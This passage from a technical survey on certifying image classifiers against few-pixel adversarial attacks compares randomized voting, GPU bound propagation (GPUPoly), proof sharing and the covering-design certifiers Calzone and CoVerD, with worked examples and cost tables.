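A voting certificate applies only to the voting classifier. Even if the vote on an MNIST image is certified against eight changed pixels, changing one pixel may fool the underlying network when it classifies the whole image. Voting also makes the classifier harder to attack in practice. In Levine and Feizi's tests on MNIST, an attack had to change a median of 31 pixels to defeat the vote, compared with 9 for an ordinary network. The gap between 31 and the certified median of 8 may be due to a loose certificate, a weak attack or both.

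With random copies, the certificate can also be wrong. At 95% confidence, up to 50 in 1,000 images on average could receive a false certificate. Levine and Feizi reduced this risk by requiring 99.9% confidence and using 100,000 copies, and the median budgets on MNIST and ImageNet did not change. *LipNeXt* (2026) nevertheless argues that even an error rate below 0.1% is unacceptable where security is critical. Certificates based on fixed parts avoid this objection because they are exact.

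The number of passes does not have to grow with the number of pixel sets. A vote over 10,000 copies takes 10,000 passes whether t is 4 or 5. Certifying a larger t requires a clearer majority and, beyond some point, a smaller K, which lowers accuracy.

Finally, the voting classifier needs many passes even when nobody asks for a certificate. Suppose a system makes n predictions and certifies m of them. The cost is

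- n passes and m verifications for an ordinary network,
- 1,000n + 10,000m passes for voting on random pixels,
- Tn passes for voting on fixed parts, with certificates at almost no extra cost.

Hammoudeh and Lowd's time for random pixels on MNIST works out at 6.8 microseconds per pass. For an ordinary network, take 75 seconds per verification, the average that Deng and colleagues report for fully connected networks at t = 5. The machines and networks differ, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful:

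| | Certify 1,000 images | Predict a million labels, no certificates | Predict and certify a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 21 hours | 7 seconds | 2.4 years |
| Vote on random pixels | 75 seconds | 1.9 hours | 21 hours |
| Vote on 60 fixed parts | 3 seconds | 48 minutes | 48 minutes |

On these figures, voting on random pixels takes less computation overall as long as the system makes fewer than about 11,000 predictions for each one it certifies. For voting on fixed parts, the break-even point is about 26,000. Both methods therefore take less computation for a system that needs a guarantee for every input, but more for a developer who only wants to check a few hundred test images before releasing a heavily used model.

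### Reducing the cost per prediction

To reduce the computation needed for voting, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the certificate with a test that needs a single pass. They tune the test on a set of sample images so that, on average over future inputs, at most 5% pass it after an attack has changed their label. This guarantee is weaker than a certificate for each image. In their ImageNet experiment, the passes needed for certification fell from 1,950 to one, and the share of images certified fell from 70% to 56%. Finding the label still took 50 passes, so the total fell from 2,000 to 51. Running the full certificate whenever the test failed raised the share to 72%, but the total was then 829 passes.

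That experiment used random noise and small changes to all pixels. Extending the method to sparse attacks looks difficult, because its 5% limit has to hold after allowing for the largest shift an attacker can cause. On MNIST with K = 45, a single changed pixel already allows a shift of 5.7%. A small enough K would keep the shift under 5%, but would again reduce accuracy.

### When to use which

Voting suits systems that need a guarantee for each new input, especially with large images or perturbation budgets. It treats the network as a black box, so it works with any architecture that can learn from partial inputs. Voting also applies to text, and *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) studies classifiers that vote over random subsets of a text's words.

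Verifying the ordinary network makes more sense when the network already exists, accuracy matters more than certifying a large perturbation budget, or most predictions need no certificate. The network keeps its full accuracy and still predicts in one pass, and the proof is exact. A complete certifier can also return an attack if the network is not robust, whereas a vote that is too close shows only that the certificate failed.

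## Bound propagation on graphics processors, from 2021

If the network cannot be changed, the running time depends on how long each query takes. In 2020, DeepPoly still ran on CPUs. A typical query on an MNIST network with six hidden layers of 500 neurons took 8.3 seconds on a 14-core machine. At that speed, checking all 306,936 pairs of pixels in one image would take about a month.

*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPUPoly, which computes the same bounds on a graphics processor. GPUPoly takes 9 milliseconds on that network. The paper was presented at a machine learning conference in 2021.

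### Back-substitution as a chain of matrix products

The backward pass, which Müller and colleagues call back-substitution, rewrites a neuron's bounds in terms of earlier and earlier layers until only pixels remain. GPUPoly does this for a whole layer at once. It stores the coefficients of the linear bounds in a matrix M, with one row for each neuron it is bounding and one column for each neuron in the layer the pass has reached.

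M starts as the layer's own weight matrix. To go back past a ReLU, the program multiplies each entry by the slope of the upper or lower line, depending on the entry's sign. To go back past an affine layer with weight matrix F, it computes the matrix product M·F. It tracks the constants separately.

In the earlier two-layer example, z₃ = h₁ + h₂ − 2.5 has the row (1, 1). Both upper lines have slope 0.5, so the row becomes (0.5, 0.5). Multiplying it by the first layer's weight matrix, which has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), gives (1, 0), the coefficients of x₁ and x₂. The constants add up to 1 + 1 − 2.5 = −0.5, so z₃ ≤ x₁ − 0.5.

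These products are why the work grows as L²n³, as stated earlier. Each product takes n³ multiplications, and bounding the neurons in layer ℓ takes ℓ − 1 products, for a total of about L²n³/2 multiplications. The work quadruples when the depth doubles and grows eightfold when the width doubles. On the 500-neuron MNIST network, the upper and lower bounds together take about 4.5 billion multiplications, roughly 2,700 times as many as a single prediction. But the entries of a product do not depend on one another, so a GPU can compute thousands of them at once.

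### Leaving out unnecessary work

In a convolutional layer, each neuron reads only a small window of the layer before, so most of the entries in M are zero. Going back one more layer widens the window according to a simple rule:

new width = (old width − 1) × stride + filter size,

where the stride is the distance between neighbouring windows. With 3 by 3 filters and a stride of 1, the width grows from 1 to 3, 5 and 7. After three layers, a neuron depends on 49 positions, under 5% of a 32 by 32 image.

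GPUPoly stores only this window, as a small matrix without gaps. The CPU version also skipped the zeros, but it stored a position next to every coefficient, and GPUs handle such scattered data badly. The windows of all neurons in a layer have the same size, so GPUPoly can calculate their positions. In residual networks, where a layer's output can also take a shortcut around later layers, GPUPoly works backward along each branch separately and adds the coefficients where the branches meet.

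GPUPoly also skips further work on neurons whose sign is already decided. Their ReLU is exactly linear, so tighter bounds on their inputs would not improve the result. The program first runs interval arithmetic through the network, then starts the backward pass only for neurons whose sign is still undecided. During the pass, it regularly recomputes their intervals and removes a neuron's row from M once its sign is decided. These shortcuts do not change the final bounds.

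How much this saves depends on how the network was trained. Müller and colleagues tested two versions of ResNet18, a residual network with 558,000 neurons. A typical query took 397 seconds on the version trained on adversarial examples and 17 milliseconds on the version trained with DiffAI, a method that optimises provable bounds. The DiffAI version was faster even though its queries allowed each pixel to change 16 times as much. But it classified only 372 of 1,000 test images correctly, compared with 823 for the other version.

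### Memory and rounding errors

For large networks, M may not fit into the GPU's memory. Between two layers of 50,000 neurons, a full matrix would have 2.5 billion entries and take up 10 gigabytes in single precision. GPUPoly splits M into groups of rows and processes them one group at a time, which works because each row is calculated separately.

Rounding is a problem for any program meant to produce proofs. Serre, Müller and colleagues give the example 2⁻²⁴ + 1 − 1 on a poster for the same work, also titled *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*. In single precision, adding from left to right gives 0, because 2⁻²⁴ is too small to change the 1. Computing 1 − 1 first gives 2⁻²⁴. A GPU adds numbers in whatever order is fastest, so a margin that is barely above zero in exact arithmetic could come out below zero when the network runs.

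GPUPoly replaces every coefficient with a small interval, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. It also widens its sums to cover rounding errors in the network's own predictions. The intervals double the memory and more than double the number of operations. They also rule out the standard matrix libraries, so Müller and colleagues wrote their own multiplication routine.

### Measured times

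Müller and colleagues ran GPUPoly on one Nvidia V100 with 16 gigabytes of memory, and compared it with the CPU version of DeepPoly on 500 images per network. The times are medians:

| Network | Neurons | Training | DeepPoly on CPU | GPUPoly | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 3,010 | ordinary | 8.3 s | 9.06 ms | 900 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 88,000 | ordinary | 271 s | 266 ms | 1,000 |
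| MNIST, convolutional | 48,000 | DiffAI | 12 s | 0.54 ms | 22,000 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 3,010 | ordinary | 15 s | 8.04 ms | 1,900 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,000 | DiffAI | 38 s | 0.73 ms | 52,000 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 230,000 | DiffAI | 309 s | 4.54 ms | 68,000 |

The paper's text reports a gain of up to 250 times on ordinarily trained networks, well below the ratios of these medians. Only part of the gain comes from the hardware, because the CPU version, unlike the GPU version, runs the full backward pass for every neuron.

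All of these queries allow small changes to every pixel. GPUPoly accepts any box, so it can also handle a few pixels that vary over their full range, but the times may differ because different neurons are undecided. If each of those queries also took 9.06 milliseconds, one GPU could check every pair of pixels in an MNIST image in 46 minutes instead of a month. Checking every set of three pixels takes 261 times as many queries as checking every pair, so a 900-fold speed-up allows for little more than one extra pixel.

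Medians can also be misleading for a sparse ball, because the total time depends on the mean. On DiffAI networks most queries finish almost immediately, but a few take orders of magnitude longer. The median for the largest network, with 34 layers and almost a million neurons, is 34.5 milliseconds, while the abstract of *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2021) in the conference proceedings gives about 22 seconds. The second figure could be so much higher because it is a mean, but the abstract does not specify whether it is.

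Müller and colleagues also compared GPUPoly with CROWN-IBP, a GPU method that uses interval arithmetic for the hidden layers and a backward pass only for the output. On the fully connected MNIST network, CROWN-IBP was about 70 times faster but proved none of the 9,844 images robust, while GPUPoly, which computes tighter bounds, proved 7,291. On a network trained with CROWN-IBP, GPUPoly took 15 times as long as CROWN-IBP and proved only six more images robust (9,338 compared with 9,332).

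### Faster passes since 2025

GPUPoly's checks during the backward pass use the intervals of whichever layer the pass has reached, which are often too loose to settle a neuron's sign. *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues, 2025) describes a tighter check. Before the backward pass, a faster forward pass computes linear bounds for every layer in terms of the input. At each step back, the program can use these to bound neurons directly over the input and drop any whose sign is settled, without changing the final bounds.

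The jump itself takes some computation, so whether to attempt it depends on a quick estimate. On 50 ResNet18 problems where only image brightness varied slightly, Kouvaros and colleagues cut the total time from 16,056 seconds to 9,976. On a small object detector, the method halved the time for one perturbation size but reduced it by less than 5% for the other three. In one test on a CIFAR-10 network, it took 18% longer than the ordinary pass. The gains tend to disappear when perturbations are large and few neurons can be settled early. In a complete certifier, the largest reduction in time was about a quarter.

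The method works best when the input has few free dimensions, because the work for each jump is proportional to their number. A brightness change has one free dimension, and a block of 34 pixels in an MNIST image has 34, since the program can add the contribution of the other 750 pixels to the constant. Suppose the pass has reached a layer of 500 neurons, with one more such layer before the pixels. By the cost estimate of Kouvaros and colleagues, a jump saves work only if it settles at least 306 of the 500 neurons when all 784 pixels are free, or at least 32 when 34 pixels are free. This makes sparse perturbations a promising application, but Kouvaros and colleagues did not test them.

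*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou et al., 2025) speeds up branch-and-bound by shrinking the input region. Suppose two pixels range from 0 to 1 and the lower bound on a margin is x₁ + 2x₂ − 0.5. Inputs where this bound is positive need no further proof. The remaining inputs satisfy x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 0.5, so x₁ is at most 0.5 and x₂ at most 0.25. The certifier can continue with a box an eighth of the size, on which its relaxations are tighter. *Clip-and-Verify* does this on the GPU without an external solver, and in some cases it reduced the number of subproblems by 96%. For sparse balls, this method would help mainly on the small boxes where ordinary bounds fail.

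### Three kinds of parallelism

GPUs can speed up a single query by spreading its arithmetic over many cores. GPUPoly does this, and the times in the table come from it. The speedup is limited because the layers must be processed in order, and a small network may not provide enough work to keep the whole GPU busy.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen ran separate queries on several GPUs, which shortens the total time but doesn't make any single query faster. The certifier needs no special support for this, since each GPU can run its own copy. Müller and colleagues used a single GPU.

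Batching combines many queries into one tensor operation, a calculation on a large array of numbers. All queries on a network share its weights, so for 100 queries on a layer of 500 neurons, the program can stack 100 matrices of 500 rows into one with 50,000 rows and multiply it by the weights once. The slopes of the ReLU lines differ between queries, so the program has to store them separately. The number of individual multiplications stays the same, but the GPU loads the weights only once, starts fewer operations and has enough work for all its cores.

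Batching queries needs more memory. A 500 by 500 matrix takes up one megabyte, so 100 of them fit easily, but a network that needs 10 gigabytes for one query leaves no room for a second. Batching also makes it harder to drop decided neurons, since the rows to drop differ between queries.

Müller and colleagues do not describe batching for GPUPoly, but the auto_LiRPA family supports it. auto_LiRPA, the software library that Xu, Shi and colleagues published with their 2020 paper, runs the backward pass with the standard tensor operations of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework. *Fast and Complete*, by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, uses such bounds in place of linear programming in branch-and-bound, so that a GPU can process many subproblems in parallel. According to their poster, the bounds are about 100 times faster than linear programming.

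Standard operations have drawbacks as well. When Müller and colleagues tried an existing PyTorch version of the full backward pass, it ran out of memory on most of their networks. They also note that the CROWN-IBP code does not account for rounding errors. GPUPoly is therefore the safer choice for large networks and for proofs that must account for rounding errors, while batching suits large numbers of queries on small networks. Deng and colleagues later measured the effect of batching for sparse balls in FocusBranch.

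Batches can also run on several GPUs at once, so the different kinds of parallelism can be combined. None of them reduces the number of queries or the work each query requires.

### Reusing an earlier proof

Queries on the same image are often similar, so a certifier can reuse some of its work. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, store partial proofs. They pass a set of inputs through the network and enclose the possible values at a middle layer in a box. If the remaining layers give every point in that box the right label, the box becomes a template. When a later query produces a box inside the template, the certifier can skip the remaining layers because the template already proves the label.

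This can work even when the two input sets hardly overlap. Fischer and colleagues built boxes from small changes to every pixel of an MNIST image, and compared them with queries in which a patch of 2 by 2 pixels could take any values. With changes of up to 0.1, the box contained 61% of the patch queries after the first layer and 83% after the fifth. Fischer and colleagues suggest that later layers discard details that do not affect the label, and that the looser bounds in those layers also make a match more likely. Across their experiments, up to 95% of queries matched a template.

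A high match rate doesn't guarantee a large saving. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, derive a simple formula for this. If a network has L equally expensive layers, and a share ρ of queries match a template after layer k, the saving is

ρ(L − k)/L

of the total time, minus the time for building and checking templates. With seven layers and 80% matches after the second, this is 57%, a speed-up of at most 2.3 times. Even if every query matched, the speed-up could not exceed 3.5. Das and colleagues put the best result of the original method at 2.9 times.

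They also tried templates on sparse balls. They took queries from Calzone and its 2024 successor CoVerD at t = 3, some of which free 100 pixels or more, and ran 750,000 of them per network on 10 images. The original method places one template after each of two fixed layers. Their own program, FastCert, first tests 200 queries per image, and then chooses the layers and the number of templates, or uses none. The results for Calzone's queries with a forward method called DeepZ include:

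| Network | Queries matched by FastCert | Time without templates | Speed-up, fixed layers | Speed-up, FastCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained against patch attacks | 98.6% | 6,309 s | 1.91 | 2.10 |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 90.2% | 4,925 s | 1.21 | 1.34 |
| MNIST, trained on adversarial examples | 88.7% | 5,166 s | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against patch attacks | 68.4% | 7,406 s | 1.31 | 1.45 |
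| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0% | 5,071 s | 0.90 | 0.99 |

FastCert was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed layers on average, but its main advantage is that it rarely slows verification. Where templates did not help, the fixed layers made verification up to 14% slower, while FastCert made it at most 4% slower.

Das and colleagues attribute the failures to undecided neurons. Any neuron that is undecided in a query must also be undecided in a template that contains that query. If different pixels affect different neurons, a template for many queries has to leave most neurons undecided, and its bounds are then too loose to prove anything. This is most common in the first layers, where a match would save the most time.

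Das and colleagues capped the number of queries and left out the exact solver, so these results do not cover complete proofs. They also excluded DeepPoly, which was eight times slower than DeepZ in their setup. It is therefore unclear how much templates would add to a fast GPU version of DeepPoly such as GPUPoly.

### Verifying several neighbourhoods together

Exact solvers can also share work across inputs. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) introduces BaVerLy, a complete certifier that runs on CPUs. It verifies the neighbourhoods of several images as a single mixed-integer linear program (MILP), searching for one proof that covers the whole group, whereas a batched tensor operation still solves every query separately.

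BaVerLy groups images of the same class that switch on nearly the same neurons. It bounds each image's neighbourhood separately up to a middle layer, then solves the remaining layers jointly. In the joint problem, each neighbourhood has a binary variable and exactly one of these variables must be 1, which restricts the solver to the bounds of the corresponding neighbourhood. Merging the bounds into a single interval would be less precise. For example, if a neuron's output lies between 0 and 1 for one neighbourhood and between 4 and 5 for another, an interval from 0 to 5 would include values that neither can produce.

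If the solver finds no counterexample, the whole group is robust. Otherwise, the binary variable that equals 1 identifies the neighbourhood the counterexample belongs to. BaVerLy verifies that neighbourhood alone, because the counterexample may be an artefact of the bounds at the middle layer, and then continues with the rest of the group. As it runs, it learns which group size lets it prove the most neighbourhoods robust per hour.

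On sets of 100 images from the same class, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as verifying the images one by one. The largest speedup was on a small fully connected MNIST network, where the time fell from 24 hours to 6. The separate bounds are essential. When Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen instead merged the neighbourhoods into one box at the input, the program proved at most 2 of 100 images robust in ten hours, while the full method proved 95 in under an hour and a half.

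They did not test sparse balls, but suggest the approach would work for any set of inputs that splits into parts. For a sparse ball, the parts would be the boxes that go to the exact solver. In the earlier illustration, a speed-up of 2.3 would reduce 43 hours of solver time to 19. But BaVerLy measures similarity by the image at the centre of each neighbourhood, and all the boxes of a sparse ball share the same original image. It would need another way to group the boxes, such as comparing the neurons that each box leaves undecided.

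## Calzone, 2023: one query for many pixel sets

Checking every four-pixel set of one MNIST image separately would take eight GPUs about a year at 16 milliseconds per query. Calzone, which Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen (2023) presented in *Deep Learning Robustness Verification for Few-Pixel Attacks*, cuts this to minutes or hours by covering many pixel sets with each query. It computes its bounds with unmodified GPUPoly, so the saving comes entirely from running fewer queries.

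### Blocks larger than the pixel budget

Calzone relies on two observations. If a network is safe on a block of pixels, it is also safe on every subset of that block, because the subset's box lies inside the block's box. And GPUPoly can often prove a network safe on a block with many more than t pixels.

A network can be safe on every t-pixel subset of a block without being safe on the block itself. In the three-pixel example from the first section, the margin is x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ + 0.4 and the original pixels are all 0.5. The network is robust at t = 1, and one query on the block {1, 3} proves this for both pixels, because the margin stays at 0.4 or above even when both change. A query on {1, 2} fails because changing both pixels can lower the margin to −0.1. An attacker limited to one pixel cannot make that change, so the failed query does not show whether a one-pixel attack exists.

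A large block can therefore fail verification because GPUPoly's bounds are too loose or because changing more than t pixels in the block can change the network's label. Better relaxations help only with loose bounds, while splitting the block helps in both cases.

### Covering designs

To prove the whole sparse ball safe, Calzone needs a collection of blocks in which every t-pixel set lies in at least one block. Mathematicians have long studied such collections. *New constructions for covering designs* (Gordon, Kuperberg and Patashnik, 1995) defines a (v, k, t) covering design as a family of k-element blocks, chosen from v elements, such that every t-element set lies in at least one block.

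The Fano plane is a small example. It has v = 7, k = 3 and t = 2, and consists of seven blocks:

{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7}, {3,5,6}.

Seven elements form 21 pairs. Each block contains three of these pairs, and every pair appears in exactly one block. For an image with seven pixels and t = 2, a certifier could therefore run seven queries instead of 21.

The same design also covers a full MNIST image. Gordon and colleagues list a construction that replaces each element with m new ones and keeps the number of blocks. Since 784 = 7 × 112, we can divide the image into seven groups of 112 pixels and treat each group as one point of the Fano plane. Each block then contains three groups, or 336 pixels, and the seven blocks cover all 306,936 pairs of pixels. But this covering is useless in practice because a query that frees 336 of 784 pixels is unlikely to succeed. A useful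 covering needs few blocks, each small enough for GPUPoly to prove.

### The smallest possible number of blocks

For a given block size, the Schönheim bound gives a minimum number of blocks. Pick any pixel and look only at the blocks that contain it. With that pixel removed, what is left of these blocks must cover every set of t − 1 among the other v − 1 pixels. So if C(v,k,t) now stands for the size of the smallest covering, each pixel lies in at least C(v−1, k−1, t−1) blocks. Adding this up over all v pixels counts each block k times, which gives

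C(v,k,t) ≥ (v/k) × C(v−1, k−1, t−1), rounded up.

Applying this repeatedly reduces t to 1, where the smallest covering has v/k blocks, rounded up. For the Fano plane, the steps are 6/2 = 3 and 7/3 × 3 = 7, so its seven blocks are the fewest three-element blocks that can cover every pair of its points.

For an MNIST image with blocks of 35 pixels and t = 4, the steps are:

- 781/32, rounded up: 25
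- 782/33 × 25, rounded up: 593
- 783/34 × 593, rounded up: 13,657
- 784/35 × 13,657, rounded up: 305,917

A covering therefore needs at least 305,917 blocks, compared with 1.6 × 10¹⁰ four-pixel sets. If a covering of that size existed and every query succeeded, the computation would take about ten minutes instead of a year.

The same calculation for other budgets shows that blocks also slow the growth with t:

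| t | Pixel sets in an MNIST image | Minimum number of 35-pixel blocks | Sets per block needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 306,936 | 538 | 571 |
| 3 | 8.0 × 10⁷ | 12,388 | 6,459 |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 305,917 | 51,065 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10¹² | 7,762,653 | 314,000 |

Each additional pixel multiplies the number of sets by 156 to 261, but the minimum number of blocks by only 23 to 25. The number of blocks still grows exponentially, and it grows faster if a larger t forces the certifier to use smaller blocks.

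### The refinement loop

Calzone has to deal with the blocks that fail. Deng and colleagues describe its procedure, which comes down to four steps:

1. Cover the v pixels of the image with blocks of some size k.
2. Send the box neighbourhood of each block to GPUPoly.
3. If GPUPoly cannot prove a block safe and the block has more than t pixels, cover it with smaller blocks and send those to GPUPoly.
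4. If GPUPoly fails on a block of exactly t pixels, pass it to a MILP solver, which either proves it safe or returns an image with a different label.

Step 3 also uses a covering design, now for the pixels of the failed block. If GPUPoly fails on {1,2,3} in the earlier seven-pixel image, Calzone replaces this block with {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}. This adds three queries, for a total of ten. With f failed blocks, the total is 7 + 3f, which is below the original 21 queries if at most four blocks fail.

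The procedure is sound because every t-pixel set lies in a block that Calzone has either proved safe or still has to check. Once no blocks are left to check, the proof covers the whole sparse ball. Sets with fewer than t pixels need no separate check, since each is part of a t-pixel set.

Calzone is complete because every refinement makes the blocks strictly smaller. After finitely many steps, any block that still fails has t pixels, and the solver gives an exact answer for it. If the solver finds a counterexample, Calzone can stop, because the counterexample changes at most t pixels and is therefore a real attack.

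Running the solver only on sets of t pixels also keeps the problems it solves small, because a box with few free pixels usually leaves few neurons undecided. Running it on a failed 35-pixel block would take longer and might only find an image with more than t changed pixels.

### The choice of block size

The best block size depends on how quickly the success rate falls as blocks grow, which differs between networks and images. Calzone therefore estimates the success rate p(k) and the mean query time q(k) for blocks of k pixels. It does this by sampling 400 blocks of each size up to 99 pixels, according to *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024).

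Dynamic programming, a method that solves small cases first and builds larger ones from them, then finds the block sizes with the lowest expected time. Let N(a,b) be the number of b-pixel blocks in the available covering of a pixels, and let M be the mean time of a solver call. The expected time T for settling one block, including all its refinements, is

T(t) = q(t) + (1 − p(t)) × M,

T(k) = q(k) + (1 − p(k)) × min over k′ of [ N(k,k′) × T(k′) ], for k > t,

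where k′ runs from t to k − 1. The first term is the query that every block needs. The second is the probability of failure times the expected time for the best refinement. For the initial covering, the program picks the k that minimises N(v,k) × T(k).

The calculation starts at size t and works upwards, so every T(k′) is known when it is needed. At t = 4 it compares 4,560 pairs of k and k′, which takes almost no time. Sampling for the sizes from 4 to 99 takes 38,400 queries, or a little over a minute on eight GPUs at 16 milliseconds per query.

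The following invented figures illustrate the trade-off. Suppose that t = 4, all queries take equally long, and GPUPoly proves all 10-pixel blocks, 99.9% of 20-pixel blocks, 95% of 35-pixel blocks and 40% of 50-pixel blocks. Suppose also that no other block sizes are available and that all coverings reach the Schönheim bound.

A failed 20-pixel block needs 30 blocks of 10 pixels, so settling a 20-pixel block takes 1 + 0.001 × 30 = 1.03 queries on average. A failed 35-pixel block needs 14 blocks of 20 pixels, so the average is 1 + 0.05 × 14 × 1.03 = 1.72 queries. A failed 50-pixel block can be refined to either 8 blocks of 35 pixels or 53 blocks of 20 pixels. The 35-pixel blocks need fewer queries, about 14 on average compared with 55, and using them gives an average of 9.26 queries for a 50-pixel block.

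| Initial block size | Initial blocks | Expected queries per block | Total queries | Time on eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,229,296 | 1.03 | 3.3 million | 1 h 51 min |
| 35 | 305,917 | 1.72 | 526,000 | 18 min |
| 50 | 69,416 | 9.26 | 643,000 | 21 min |

Starting with 50-pixel blocks is only slightly slower than starting with 35-pixel blocks. Most of the initial queries fail, but there are so few that they take under two and a half minutes in total. Blocks that are too small are much slower here because they require three million queries at the start, even if every query succeeds. A high success rate alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing the block size.

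### Limits of the plan

A sample of 400 blocks is large enough for choosing sizes. If the true success rate is 95%, the estimate will usually lie between 93% and 97%, which in the example would put the expected number of queries per 35-pixel block between 1.4 and 2.0.

The sample is far too small to predict how often the solver must run. If GPUPoly proves all 400 sampled blocks of four pixels, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.75% at 95% confidence, or 117 million solver calls on an MNIST image. The same result would also be consistent with the rate of one in a million assumed in the first section.

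This uncertainty affects the predicted time more than the choice of block sizes does. If GPUPoly cannot prove robustness for a four-pixel box, it will almost never do so for a larger box that contains it. Calzone therefore has to send those four pixels to the solver whatever block sizes it chooses. Only tighter bounds or a faster solver can reduce the time spent on such sets.

Success rates from random blocks are also likely to be too high for refinements. A block that has just failed probably contains pixels to which the network is sensitive, and the smaller blocks inside it share those pixels, so they are likely to fail more often than random blocks of the same size. This favours slightly smaller initial blocks than the recurrence gives.

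As Deng and colleagues describe it, the plan also bases the size of the new blocks only on the size of the failed one, regardless of how far its margin bound fell below zero. A 50-pixel block that narrowly fails gets the same refinement as one that fails by a lot, although it might need only a small reduction in size.

### Results

Shapira and colleagues tested Calzone on several datasets and networks with budgets t of up to five pixels. It typically finished within a few minutes but took up to a few hours on the hardest problems, such as those at t = 5. Plain enumeration at t = 5 would take about 150 years per MNIST image on eight GPUs.

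The MILP baseline already failed to scale at t = 3, where an MNIST image has 80 million pixel sets. Calzone also needs a MILP solver for completeness, so the comparison mainly shows how much GPUPoly can reduce the solver's workload by verifying most blocks first.

The test networks were small by the standards of GPUPoly, which can handle almost a million neurons. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues reused Calzone's benchmarks in 2024, with a limit of five hours per image, and Deng and colleagues later adopted eight networks from that study:

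| Dataset | Architecture | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | fully connected | 1,000 |
| MNIST | convolutional, four networks | 3,604, 3,604, 4,504 and 34,688 |
| Fashion-MNIST | convolutional, two networks | 3,604 and 4,504 |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional | 4,852 |

Calzone's results for the largest MNIST network and for CIFAR-10 stop at t = 3. Deng and colleagues also tested these two networks only at t = 3, because the bounds are so loose that verification relies heavily on the solver even at that value. The results at t = 5 therefore apply only to the smaller networks for greyscale images, and the "few hours" figure does not cover image classifiers in general.

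### Why the coverings have too many blocks

Calzone's stored coverings have many more blocks than the Schönheim bound, a theoretical minimum. For 784 pixels, Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues report an average of 4.04 times the bound at t = 4 and 8.44 times at t = 5.

At the average ratio, a covering with 35-pixel blocks would have about 1.24 million blocks at t = 4 instead of 305,917. Each four-pixel set would lie in about four blocks, so Calzone would prove it safe about four times. With queries of 16 milliseconds on eight GPUs, checking the initial covering would take 41 minutes instead of ten. The same check would take more than 11 hours on the 88,000-neuron MNIST network for which Müller and colleagues measured a median of 266 milliseconds per query.

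Good coverings of this size are hard to construct. The simplest general method is a greedy one that repeatedly adds the block containing the most uncovered sets. Gordon and colleagues found that this often gives good results for small designs, and about 42% of the entries in their tables, which stop at v = 32, come from it. But the program has to keep a list of all possible blocks, and there are about 10⁶¹ ways to choose 35 pixels out of 784.

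For larger designs, one can combine smaller coverings. Take eight pixels, blocks of four and t = 2, and split the pixels into two halves, {1,2,3,4} and {5,6,7,8}. If both changed pixels lie in the same half, one of the two halves contains them, which takes two blocks. If there is one in each half, we can split the halves into pairs and join every pair from the left with every pair from the right:

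{1,2,5,6}, {1,2,7,8}, {3,4,5,6}, {3,4,7,8}.

The six blocks together cover all 28 pairs. Six matches the Schönheim bound, even though the pair {1,2} appears in three blocks. In larger designs, such overlap can build up. A set of t pixels can divide between the two halves in t + 1 ways, each of which needs its own combination of smaller coverings, and any excess in those coverings multiplies. Calzone uses general constructions of this kind to build its coverings. Because a covering depends only on v, k and t, Calzone can store it and reuse it for every image and network with the same number of pixels.

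The ratios of 4.04 and 8.44 may slightly overstate the waste, because the Schönheim bound is not always attainable. *New lower bounds for t-coverings* (2017) identifies infinite families of designs that need more blocks than the bound. There is also a wide gap between the bound and the covering sizes that existence results guarantee. Gordon and colleagues cite a theorem by Erdős and Spencer that guarantees a covering in which the average t-element set lies in at most 1 + ln C(k,t) blocks, where C(k,t) is the number of t-element sets in a block. For 35-pixel blocks and t = 4, this maximum is 11.9, so Calzone's coverings are much better than the theorem guarantees. Rödl proved that the average can approach the ideal value of one as v grows with k and t fixed. *Asymptotically optimal covering designs* shows that the greedy method achieves this too, but neither result guarantees a good covering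 at v = 784.

The excess matters most at t = 5. In five hours, eight GPUs can run nine million queries of 16 milliseconds each. If the coverings met the Schönheim bound, that would be enough for blocks of 34 pixels. With 8.44 times as many blocks, each block would have to contain about 51 pixels, and even then every query would have to succeed. A poor covering slows Calzone both by adding redundant queries and by forcing it to use larger blocks, which GPUPoly is less likely to verify. Finite geometries, such as the Fano plane, give much better coverings, but only for certain combinations of v, k and t.

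## CoVerD, 2024: fewer blocks of unequal size

Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues presented CoVerD, the successor to Calzone, at the 2024 conference on Computer Aided Verification, in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*. CoVerD keeps Calzone's bounds, exact solver and refinement loop, and replaces only the first covering, which largely determines the running time. This covering spans all 784 pixels of the image, so it is far larger than the coverings for failed blocks, which span a few dozen, and any of its blocks may need refinement. CoVerD takes its first covering from projective geometry, the branch of mathematics that includes the Fano plane.

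### Coverings made of equations

Each block of the Fano plane is the solution set of a simple equation. In binary, the numbers 1 to 7 are 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111. The block {1,2,3} contains the numbers whose first digit is 0, and {1,6,7} contains those whose first two digits have an even sum. The seven ways to choose which digits to add give the seven blocks.

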